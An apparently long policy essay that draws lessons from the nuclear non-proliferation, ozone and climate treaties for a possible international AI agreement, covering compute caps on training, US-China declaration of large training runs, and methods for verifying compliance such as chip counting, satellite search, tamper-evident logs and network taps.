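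In May 2026 North Korea again declared that the treaty did not bind it, according to New Kerala's *North Korea Declares Itself Not Bound by NPT, Rejects UN Pressure*. The parties were then holding their five-yearly review conference in New York. Their last draft did not mention North Korea's programme, but the conference still failed, as the previous two had.

### Iran and the limits of enforcement

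Iran is a better test of enforcement because it has remained a party. The NPT does not forbid a state to enrich uranium as long as inspectors can account for it, so a party can lawfully come close to a weapon. According to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), the IAEA said in June 2026 that Iran was the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty producing uranium enriched to 60%. Bomb designers usually want about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60%.

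The IAEA first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and several rounds of sanctions followed. A 2015 deal suspended them in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Under the deal's "snapback" clause, if a participant complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote, and none could use its veto to block them. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, seven years after the United States had abandoned the deal.

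Russia and China say that the three had no right to do so and that the sanctions are not in force. In September 2026 they vetoed an American-backed resolution to renew the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions (Euronews, *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions*, 2026). Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions on paper, but it could not make Russia and China, both major trading powers, apply them.

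By then inspections had largely collapsed. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the new plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

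Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, told the Security Council in October that inspectors could not verify Iran's declared material, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (Anews, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). If all of that uranium is enriched to 60%, it contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb. The IAEA assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 may be enough for one bomb, so the unverified stock could supply about ten after further enrichment.

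Iran and the IAEA give different accounts of inspectors' access. Iran's ambassador claimed in June 2026 that inspectors could visit every undamaged facility, Newsday reported. Grossi told the Council in October that inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant. Iran says that safe access to the bombed sites is impossible, and its president has offered verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

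On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any action. At the board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

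In September, members of Iran's parliament submitted a bill to leave the NPT. ABC Color's *Araqchí afirma que "existe un debate" en Irán* (2026) reports that on 5 December Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said Iran was not considering withdrawal but was debating its nuclear doctrine, because membership had not protected its facilities from attack. Iran says that even its friends China and Russia oppose a change in the doctrine, according to AFP's *China and Russia oppose change to Iran's nuclear doctrine* (2026).

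The inspectors did what they could by reporting that Iran was not cooperating. The failure came afterwards, when the permanent members of the Security Council disagreed and two states used force. Bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also left the world knowing much less about where the uranium is. Other governments may notice that North Korea left the treaty, built the bomb and has not suffered such an attack. Araghchi's complaint omits that Iran left inspectors' questions unanswered for years before the first strike, but a state that might one day admit inspectors to its data centres would still want to know whether doing so would help its rivals choose targets.

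### Would a few outsiders be tolerable for AI?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The NPT probably deserves much of the credit, although alliances protected Japan and West Germany without a bomb of their own, and American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, then dismantled them and joined in 1991. The treaty itself helped by letting neighbours see that they were not the only ones holding back. Grossi told the Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 and reached conclusions about 179 states.

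A similar result might not be good enough for AI. The draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, credits the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states. But it equates the danger of a single superintelligence built by any non-signatory with that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. Other states can deter a new nuclear power because it mostly wants to survive, but they may be unable to deter a superintelligence that its own makers cannot control, and the harm would spread beyond the state where it was built.

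How much this matters depends on time as well as numbers. If each of $n$ outsiders has an independent chance $p$ of succeeding in any year, the chance that at least one succeeds within $T$ years is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^{nT}$$

With four outsiders and an invented 2% chance of success each per year, $P$ is about 15% after two years and 55% after ten. Anyone who expects the first success to be fatal should not accept those odds permanently. But without a treaty the leading developers would be racing too, with a much higher $p$ than any outsider, so even partial coverage could provide valuable time.

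Finke designs an agreement on that basis. It would cap the computation used for training. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China sign, while some states with much less ability to develop frontier AI remain outside. If one of those states caught up, a signatory could withdraw under an "extraordinary events" clause modelled partly on the NPT's. Because of how states have used such clauses, Finke would leave it out if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Allowing states to remain outside therefore makes it easier for members to leave the agreement.

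The time gained could be short. If an outsider started with a hundredth of the permitted computation and tripled its supply every year, it would reach the cap in just over four years. If better methods also tripled what it got from each operation every year, it would match a run at today's cap in about two years. Restricting its supply of chips would lengthen both periods. Stealing a finished model could reduce them to almost nothing. North Korea had no comparable shortcut and had to produce its own plutonium.

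The argument that states outside a treaty could undermine it is persuasive for a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence forever. It does not show that a treaty should wait for every state, provided that those left out are well behind and short of chips. The NPT could begin without France and China because its central aim was to stop new states getting the bomb, and those two already had it. A cap on AI training would need the United States and China from the start. The NPT also set no date for using the time it bought to disarm. An AI agreement would have perhaps two to four years, so its plans for safety research would need dates.

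## The ozone treaties: a framework first, binding cuts later

In 1985 states agreed a convention on the ozone layer that required research and meetings but limited no chemical. Two and a half years later they added a protocol with binding cuts, and every member of the United Nations has since joined both. The ozone treaties are the best reason to think a first AI treaty without limits could still lead to them. But states took the same approach to climate change from 1992, with much weaker results.

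### Research and meetings, without cuts

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 chemists proposed that CFCs might destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs in non-essential sprays in 1978, according to an OECD chronology.

When governments met in Vienna in March 1985, they disagreed about what to limit. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to restrict CFC sprays, as most of the group had already done. The European Community already had a cap on production capacity and preferred that approach. Each side was proposing a rule that would require it to change little. The governments settled for a convention that set no limits and a resolution to keep negotiating and, if possible, adopt a protocol in 1987.

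The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1985) obliges parties to take "appropriate measures" to protect people and the environment. They must cooperate on policies to control activities "should it be found" that those activities damage the ozone layer. The research duties are more detailed and cover atmospheric chemistry, health effects and alternative substances. Any body that receives confidential information must combine it with other data before sharing it. The convention also created a Conference of the Parties that could adopt protocols if members saw the draft six months in advance.

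Shortly after the convention opened for signature, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Their discovery probably did more to bring about the protocol than any clause in the convention, but negotiators already had a forum and a target date.

### Cuts that parties could tighten

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 initially covered five CFCs and three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries had to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

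The amended text is in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). It limits both production and consumption, and defines consumption as

$$C = P + I - E$$

where $P$ is production, $I$ imports and $E$ exports. Each tonne counts according to the damage it does, so a tonne of halon-1301 counts ten times as much as a tonne of CFC-11. If the protocol had limited production alone, a country could have closed its factories and imported the same chemicals from a non-party.

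The Montreal Protocol could enter into force once eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it, provided they accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. States that hardly used the chemicals therefore could not bring it into force by themselves. No small state could block it alone, whereas any of the 44 states listed in the test ban treaty can block that treaty by not ratifying it. The protocol took effect on schedule on 1 January 1989.

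The Montreal Protocol's most unusual device is the "adjustment", which lets the parties tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers by a decision at one of their meetings. The decision binds all of them about six months later, without new ratification. The parties must first seek consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. In 1990 the parties used adjustments to replace the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries to the start of 1996.

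Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties have used amendments to go well beyond the original subject. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 limits hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many products and warm the climate without harming ozone.

Panels of experts supply the evidence for these decisions. The parties must review the controls at least every four years, and they convene the panels at least a year before each review. One panel covers atmospheric science, another the effects on health and the environment, and a third technology and cost. Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues write in *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance* (2024) that the technology panel includes people from industry, who can tell governments whether a substitute works.

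Governments would find majority votes on a compute threshold harder to accept than votes on refrigerants, because a state could be outvoted on a matter of military and economic power. Any ozone party could withdraw with a year's notice after its first four years under the controls, though none has done so.

### Time and money for poorer states

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts for ten years. Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues report that more than 140 countries eventually qualified. The delay was fair because rich countries had caused most of the damage, but it left a large gap. At 0.3 kilograms per person, China could lawfully have used more than 300,000 tonnes a year, close to a third of the world's annual CFC use in the late 1980s.

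*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis of the protocol, argues that this grace period made the agreement less stable. It also argues that developing countries could have used their strong bargaining position to demand more money. China and India did hold out at first. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

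Rich countries pay into the fund according to the scale the UN uses for its own budget, and rich and developing countries have a balanced share of the seats on its executive committee. By July 2007, rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). The fund has supported more than 8,600 projects. If a developing country cannot meet its limits because it has not received the money, it can notify the other parties, who then suspend any compliance proceedings until they have discussed the case.

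### Dealing with breaches

The 1987 text contained almost nothing on enforcement. Article 8 only required the parties to approve procedures for non-compliance at their first meeting. They adopted an interim procedure in 1990 and a permanent one in 1992. A committee of ten parties hears cases, including those of governments that report their own difficulties, and the parties can respond with assistance, a warning or the suspension of rights under the protocol.

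Russia tested the noncompliance procedure in 1995, when it warned that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The parties restricted its exports of the chemicals, while foreign donors helped pay to close its factories. Russia ended production in 2000, several years late. Leaving the procedure out of the original protocol did little harm here, because the protocol set a date for agreeing on one and the first major deadlines were still years away at signing.

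The protocol has no inspectors. Parties report their own production and trade each year, and scientists can check the totals by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for about five years, although governments were reporting almost no production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government stepped up enforcement. Air sampling exposed the breach, but slowly, and a secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

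### Closing markets to outsiders

The original trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect. Later bans would cover products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Parties also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals. A 1990 amendment added a ban on exporting the chemicals to non-parties.

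A non-party could escape these restrictions by showing that it fully complied with the limits. The rules therefore put pressure on states to comply even if they had political reasons not to join. A later clause, quoted by UNEP, treats a state as a non-party for any substance whose controls it has not accepted, so a state that accepted the early controls but declined later ones could still lose trade.

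To see how a trade ban changes a state's choice, let $G$ be what the state gains by joining instead of staying out. Suppose that cutting its chemicals costs it $c$, while the ozone those cuts save is worth $b$ to it. Let $s$ be the share of the world market that already belongs to the treaty. Without a trade ban, a state outside can also win business from the parties' restricted factories, worth up to $g$:

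$$G_{\text{no ban}} = b - c - gs$$

With a ban, it cannot win that business, and it loses trade with the parties worth up to $L$:

$$G_{\text{ban}} = b - c + Ls$$

The table uses invented values of $b = 3$, $c = 10$, $g = 4$ and $L = 20$.

| Share of the world market inside the treaty | Gain from joining, no ban | Gain from joining, with ban |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| One third | −8.3 | −0.3 |
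| Two thirds | −9.7 | +6.3 |
| All other states | −11.0 | +13.0 |

Each new member makes staying out more profitable if there is no ban, but makes joining more attractive if there is one. In this example, joining with the ban in place becomes more profitable than staying out once the treaty covers 35% of the market. The requirement for two thirds of world consumption would put the treaty above that level from its first day.

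*Earth stewardship* uses game theory to describe the same change. Conditional cooperation can turn a prisoner's dilemma, in which every state does better by defecting, into a coordination problem with more than one stable outcome. In the example above, the outcome is stable if every state joins and also if none does. A trade ban therefore does little until a large enough group has joined for other reasons.

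States must also believe that the parties will carry out the threat to restrict trade. Barrett argues that states did believe this, because the ban protected the parties' own efforts by stopping production from moving to non-parties, which economists call leakage. He adds that the parties never had to impose the restrictions. Many accounts credit the trade rules with bringing in South Korea, a large exporter of cars and electrical goods, which joined in 1992. The rules put less pressure on countries with large markets of their own, and for China and India the fund probably mattered more.

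### What the protocol achieved

Twenty-four countries negotiated the cuts in 1987, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Finke notes that the ozone convention now has 198 parties. The world produced about a million tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1980s. Except for latecomers such as Russia, industrial countries had phased them out by the end of 1995, apart from small exempted uses. The worldwide phase-out followed in 2010. The total reduction in ozone-depleting substances is nearly 99%, according to UN figures. Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues report that scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by 2040, though recovery over the poles will take longer.

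The protocol does not deserve all the credit, because some countries had restricted spray cans years earlier and public alarm about the ozone hole would have led to further national laws. But those laws would probably not have closed factories in countries that wanted to export.

### The climate regime took the same route

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change also set a goal, created regular meetings and left binding cuts for later. Nearly every state joined. Barrett points out that compliance was perfect because the convention did not require any state to cut emissions.

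The 1997 Kyoto Protocol added emissions limits for industrial countries, averaging a cut of about 5% for 2008 to 2012. The United States did not ratify it, and developing countries had no limits. Russia's limit was so generous that the country had spare allowances to sell. Canada ratified the protocol but was 30% above its target in 2005, and later withdrew.

Kyoto's enforcement was weak because its penalty was, as Barrett puts it, self-inflicted. A country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to take part, or miss its target again.

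Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state sets its own target. This approach attracted almost every country, but the duties are light and many states do not meet them. Finke reports that updated national plans were due in February 2025 and that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by that September. The United States has left twice. Global emissions are higher than in 1992, although cheaper solar power and batteries have slowed their growth.

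Barrett blames some of the difference on treaty design. Montreal's cuts were permanent and eventually applied to all countries, while Kyoto's lasted five years and covered only some. Kyoto also had no trade restrictions. But the problems themselves differed at least as much:

- **Substitutes:** industry could replace CFCs in most uses within about a decade. In the 1990s there was no comparably cheap replacement for coal, oil and gas.
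- **Cost:** cutting CFCs was cheap compared with the skin cancer it would prevent. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that the benefits even justified some influential states in acting alone.
- **Producers:** a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, cars, farms and forests in every country.
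- **Industry's interest:** the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to sell the replacements, so the protocol opened a new market for them as it closed the old one. Oil and coal companies had much more to lose.

Trade measures are also harder to apply to carbon. Customs officers can find out whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but making two identical steel bars may have produced very different emissions, depending on how each factory got its electricity. The ozone parties faced a similar problem with products made with CFCs that no longer contained them, and gave up on banning those products.

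Frontier AI, like ozone-depleting chemicals, has few producers. But limiting it looks more like limiting greenhouse gas emissions, because a limit on training could mean giving up large economic and military benefits, and nobody has a safe substitute. Some AI companies might welcome a rule that also restrained their rivals, but they would not have a replacement product to sell. Negotiators of an AI framework convention therefore could not count on industry to make its protocols easier to agree, as negotiators of the ozone treaties could.

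### Two designs for an AI framework convention

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas nevertheless argue that a framework convention may be the only practical route to a broad AI treaty. They fear that the United States and its allies might otherwise agree on one set of rules while China led a separate group of countries. A framework could keep both sides in one system, starting with vague duties and letting the rules develop as governments learned more about the technology.

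They acknowledge that protocols often take a long time to follow. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. The two protocols to the UN's biodiversity convention took ten and twenty-one years. The ozone protocol, however, entered into force within four months of its convention. They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that needing a framework convention is already a sign of political stalemate.

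Their answer is a hybrid. The first text would cover many issues in general terms but include detailed duties wherever states already agree:

- It would ban some kinds of AI, such as highly advanced systems that might escape their developers' control or that anyone could easily misuse.
- An international institution would check compliance from the start. If states could not agree on a full system, they would begin with a basic one that the Conference of the Parties could develop without a protocol.
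- The treaty would list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates.
- States that followed its standards would get better access to markets or to the benefits of AI.

The list with dates is the easiest part to defend, because the Vienna conference's 1987 target had a similar purpose. The bans are harder to defend. Villalobos and Maas cite two signs of common ground: UN resolutions calling for AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and a growing view among governments and experts that some uses need a ban. But the resolutions are weak evidence that states would accept a binding ban.

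*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes putting less in the first text. The convention would state the aim of beneficial, safe and inclusive AI, set out principles and create a Conference of the Parties, with general procedures for reviewing progress and settling disputes. The paper suggests leaving other institutions to protocols so that agreement can be reached quickly.

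They outline nine possible protocols. Three would deal with sharing AI's benefits, and two with how the world makes decisions about its future. The remaining four would cover public safety, concentration of power, manipulation and military use. Public safety would come early, with different rules for four levels of risk:

1. **Negligible risk:** states need no common rules.
2. **Manageable risk:** developers and users need a licence that meets international standards.
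3. **Tolerable risk:** only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system.
4. **Unacceptable risk:** nobody may build it until adequate safety methods exist.

A political council would set the boundaries between levels, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and another body would settle disputes. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, though Cass-Beggs and colleagues want it to apply everywhere eventually.

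The scheme depends on measuring risk, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe the available methods as in their infancy. They recommend using the most cautious of the reasonable estimates, which would also give developers a reason to improve the methods. But a government whose company had just lost permission to build a model would probably dispute the estimate, and the council would then face a political fight over every important case.

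The two proposals differ most on verification. Villalobos and Maas want at least some of it in the first treaty, while Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave it to the safety protocol. If the protocol came years later, or a leading state refused to join it, their framework could end up like the climate convention, which has nearly every state as a member but imposes few obligations. Montreal's trade rules reduced that risk by making it costly to stay outside the protocol. A similar rule for AI would probably have to restrict chips, since border checks cannot easily stop people from using a model over the internet.

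Barrett argues that because Kyoto put all greenhouse gases and sectors into one agreement, its enforcement could be only as strong as the hardest gas or sector allowed. Barrett recommends separate but linked agreements, each with its own means of enforcement. A broad AI convention could work the same way, provided that states could limit dangerous training runs without first settling benefit-sharing or military use.

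### Limits first, other terms later

The main objection to copying the Vienna Convention is that its approach would be too slow for AI. Finke contrasts ozone depletion, which was slow and roughly linear, with AI development, which is fast and exponential. A first stage devoted only to research and meetings might not end until the systems it was meant to prevent already existed.

In reply, Finke proposes that the cap on training apply from the start and that the parties settle the conditions for relaxing it later. A new organisation would spend up to five years working out what evidence should allow larger training runs. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Watching the cap in operation would also help researchers judge how it affected safety work.

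A treaty capping training runs at the size of today's largest would be closer to the Montreal Protocol than to the Vienna Convention. Montreal's first control was a freeze at 1986 levels, which did not require anyone to close a factory immediately. The cap would similarly let developers continue at their present scale, slowing progress without stopping it.

Immediate limits in a first AI treaty would make agreement harder and would need to be checked from the start. The ozone parties, by contrast, could begin with self-reporting because measurements of the atmosphere provided a rough check on the reported totals.

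Under Finke's plan, if the parties cannot agree on conditions for relaxing the cap by the end of the five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A state that wanted to escape the cap could therefore reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to lapse. The parties could prevent this by keeping the cap in place until they voted to raise it, but some governments would then refuse to sign.

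## A proposed US-China agreement to declare large training runs

An AI agreement could begin by requiring countries to declare large training runs, without limiting them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines one under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold and let monitors follow it. An undeclared run above the threshold would break the agreement, but a declared run could be any size.

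This agreement would still need most of the verification that a cap on training needs. Each government would have to believe that the other has described its declared runs accurately and has no undeclared ones under way. The second belief is harder to justify because it requires evidence that no such runs exist. Daley offers the agreement as a demanding test case and does not suggest that the two countries adopt it as it stands.

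### Warning instead of limits

Each country's law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly run technical secretariat would receive narrowly defined reports on chip use and compare them with chip inventories. The secretariat could ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested a breach there. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. They would also need help from other states that host relevant chips and cloud services.

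In return, each government would be warned when its rival began an unusually large run, giving it weeks or months to prepare its defences or start a run of its own. It would also have less reason to rush if it could be fairly sure that no such run was under way.

China would also get evidence about American systems that does not come from American companies. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong complains that outsiders cannot tell who assessed Anthropic's Mythos model before its release. The United States would learn things about Chinese training that satellite images and export records cannot show.

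Daley thinks both sides would want this exchange only if both expect to go on developing frontier AI, neither believes a small lead will become permanent, and both would lose more from an emergency effort to catch up than they gain from secrecy. If the leader thinks a few months' advantage could decide the contest, it would refuse the agreement, even though the laggard would welcome it, because declaring its runs would only tell the other side when to speed up.

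That is a real obstacle, because President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The leading country might still agree if it was unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last. Such an agreement therefore probably has the best chance while the two countries are close and neither can predict far ahead.

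The autumn 2026 summit understandings include no verification measures, and American analysts disagree about whether the new dialogue should aim for mutual limits. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings objects that this would treat the dialogue as an arms control negotiation.

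The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) goes further and calls it a category error to count and cap a general-purpose technology as if it were a weapon. The objection is stronger against a cap than against declarations, because declarations would leave each country free to build what it wants. But monitors would still have to count chips, and the same kinds of chips serve hospitals, search engines and armies.

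Neither government collects everything it would have to pass on. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. They add that the main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, about a sixth of its British counterpart's.

Chinese regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms when it offers a generative AI service to the public, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. A company that trained a model only for its own use might have far fewer obligations to regulators. Both countries would need new domestic laws before they could reliably declare large training runs.

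### What monitors would have to show

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four tasks:

1. Show that a declared model came from the computation its developer describes.
2. Show that declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as an acceptable result on a safety test.
3. Show that known data centres are doing nothing undeclared.
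4. Show that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

An agreement that only requires declarations can mostly skip the second task, so it is easier to verify than a treaty that sets safety standards.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They designed each layer to provide evidence largely independent of the others, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once. They expect a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

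*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under the first, cryptographic evidence under the second, and chips and networks under the third. The researchers say the mechanisms vary in maturity. Their agreement on a common list is useful in itself, though it does not commit either government.

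The table gives the state of each method in December 2026.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | How many chips a declared data centre holds | Works today, given access |
| Satellite search | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | Works today, unless someone hides them well |
| Tamper-evident logs | Whether an operator has changed its records | The basic technique works today; a treaty system is only proposed |
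| Attestation by the chip | Which software a chip ran, or roughly where it is | Early versions exist, but are too weak against a state |
| Network taps | What data entered and left a data centre | Only proposed |
| Power and current sensors | Signs of undeclared computation | Laboratory prototypes |
| Re-running part of a workload | Whether declared work matches its record | Only proposed for use between rival states |
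| On-site inspection | Whether equipment and its use match declarations | Works today, given access |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees know | Work today, with uncertain results |

### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes starting by tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run across several sites, so a monitor who watches only the largest buildings could miss it. Chips also come from a narrow supply chain. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need.

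The method needs no new technology. Each country declares its chips, inspectors count them at the data centres, and cameras then show whether any leave. Monitors at the factories track new chips until someone installs them at a declared site. If that tracking works, the search for hidden chips is mostly a one-time task when the agreement begins, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

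A small error in the count can still leave room for a large run. Let $N$ be the number of chips, $e$ the fraction the count misses, $r$ the operations each chip performs per second in practice, and $C$ the size of the hidden run. The time the run takes is

$$t = \frac{C}{e \times N \times r}$$

Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents and inspectors miss 2% of them, or 20,000 chips. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second each, those chips would complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 145 days. For the run to take at least a year, inspectors could miss no more than about 0.8%. If the country had ten million H100-equivalents and inspectors still missed 2%, the run would take about two weeks.

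The illustration is a worst case, because a miscount can come from broken chips, spare parts or bad paperwork as easily as from a secret cluster. To train a large model, the missing chips would also need to work together, with enough power, cooling and networking.

Public information is much less precise than an inspection would be. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Sales records and factory data would probably reduce that number, but governments would have to start collecting them before the agreement took effect.

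### Finding data centres from outside

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need, starting with national technical means, which the 1963 test ban relied on.

Satellites are good at finding large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier that, in its sample, found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container.

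In the illustration above, 20,000 chips in one building would draw about 20 megawatts, so satellites would probably find the building if nobody had tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think observers can rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

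Electricity records are less distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock. Monitors could use electricity records to choose sites for a closer look, but they would need the local utility's cooperation to get the records.

### Records that an operator cannot rewrite

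Once monitors know where the chips are, they need to know what jobs ran on them. An operator could keep a log of every job but rewrite it before an inspection. Cryptographic hashes can reveal such changes. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string.

The operator would send the secretariat a hash of each record as soon as it made the record, and keep the record itself. Months later, the secretariat could ask for a particular record, recalculate the hash and check whether it matched. A match would show that the operator had not changed the record since sending the hash, but the record could have been false from the start.

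Random checks can deal with part of that problem with modest effort. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, so the method could work for very large data centres. But the calculation assumes that a checker always recognises a false record.

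A verifier can check a training run by repeating only a small part of it. During training, a developer regularly saves the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a system in which the developer logs these snapshots and the data used between them. The verifier starts from one snapshot, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the snapshot the developer logged at that point.

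Repeating a calculation on AI chips does not always produce exactly the same numbers, so the verifier must accept small differences, which a cheater may try to exploit. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to pass the check as an unsolved problem.

The verifier also needs somewhere to repeat the work. An American company would not send its weights to a Chinese data centre, nor would a Chinese company send its weights to an American one. Both governments would need to build a data centre that each believed the other could not secretly control or copy from, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

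Re-running a workload confirms only the work that an operator declares. To look for undeclared work, Scher and Thiergart suggest compute accounting, in which a data centre adds up the chip-hours it can explain and shows that too few remain for a forbidden run. In their example, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A million chips provide almost 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, so operators would have to explain more than 99% of that time to rule out such a run. That would be demanding, because chips fail, sit idle and switch between customers.

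### Evidence from chips, networks and power

A chip can in principle provide evidence of its own activity by using a secret key to sign a statement about the software it has run, a process called attestation. It can also help prove its location by responding to signals from servers in known places, because a distant chip takes longer to reply. Some chips on the market already have related security features. Baker and colleagues think this layer of verification could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

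The weak point is that both countries would have to trust the chips. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false statements, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. Each country would also have to trust chips designed by the other's companies. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique was enough to rule out flaws that a capable adversary had hidden in a chip. Replacing millions of insecure chips could take years.

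A more ambitious idea is a cryptographic lock that would prevent a training run from starting until several parties approved it. No prototype exists, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A declaration agreement would not need the lock, because neither side would have a veto over the other's runs.

Network taps do not rely on the AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash the traffic, send the hashes to the verifier and remove places where an operator could hide messages. Optical splitters would let each side see what the other received, so neither would need to trust the other's processor.

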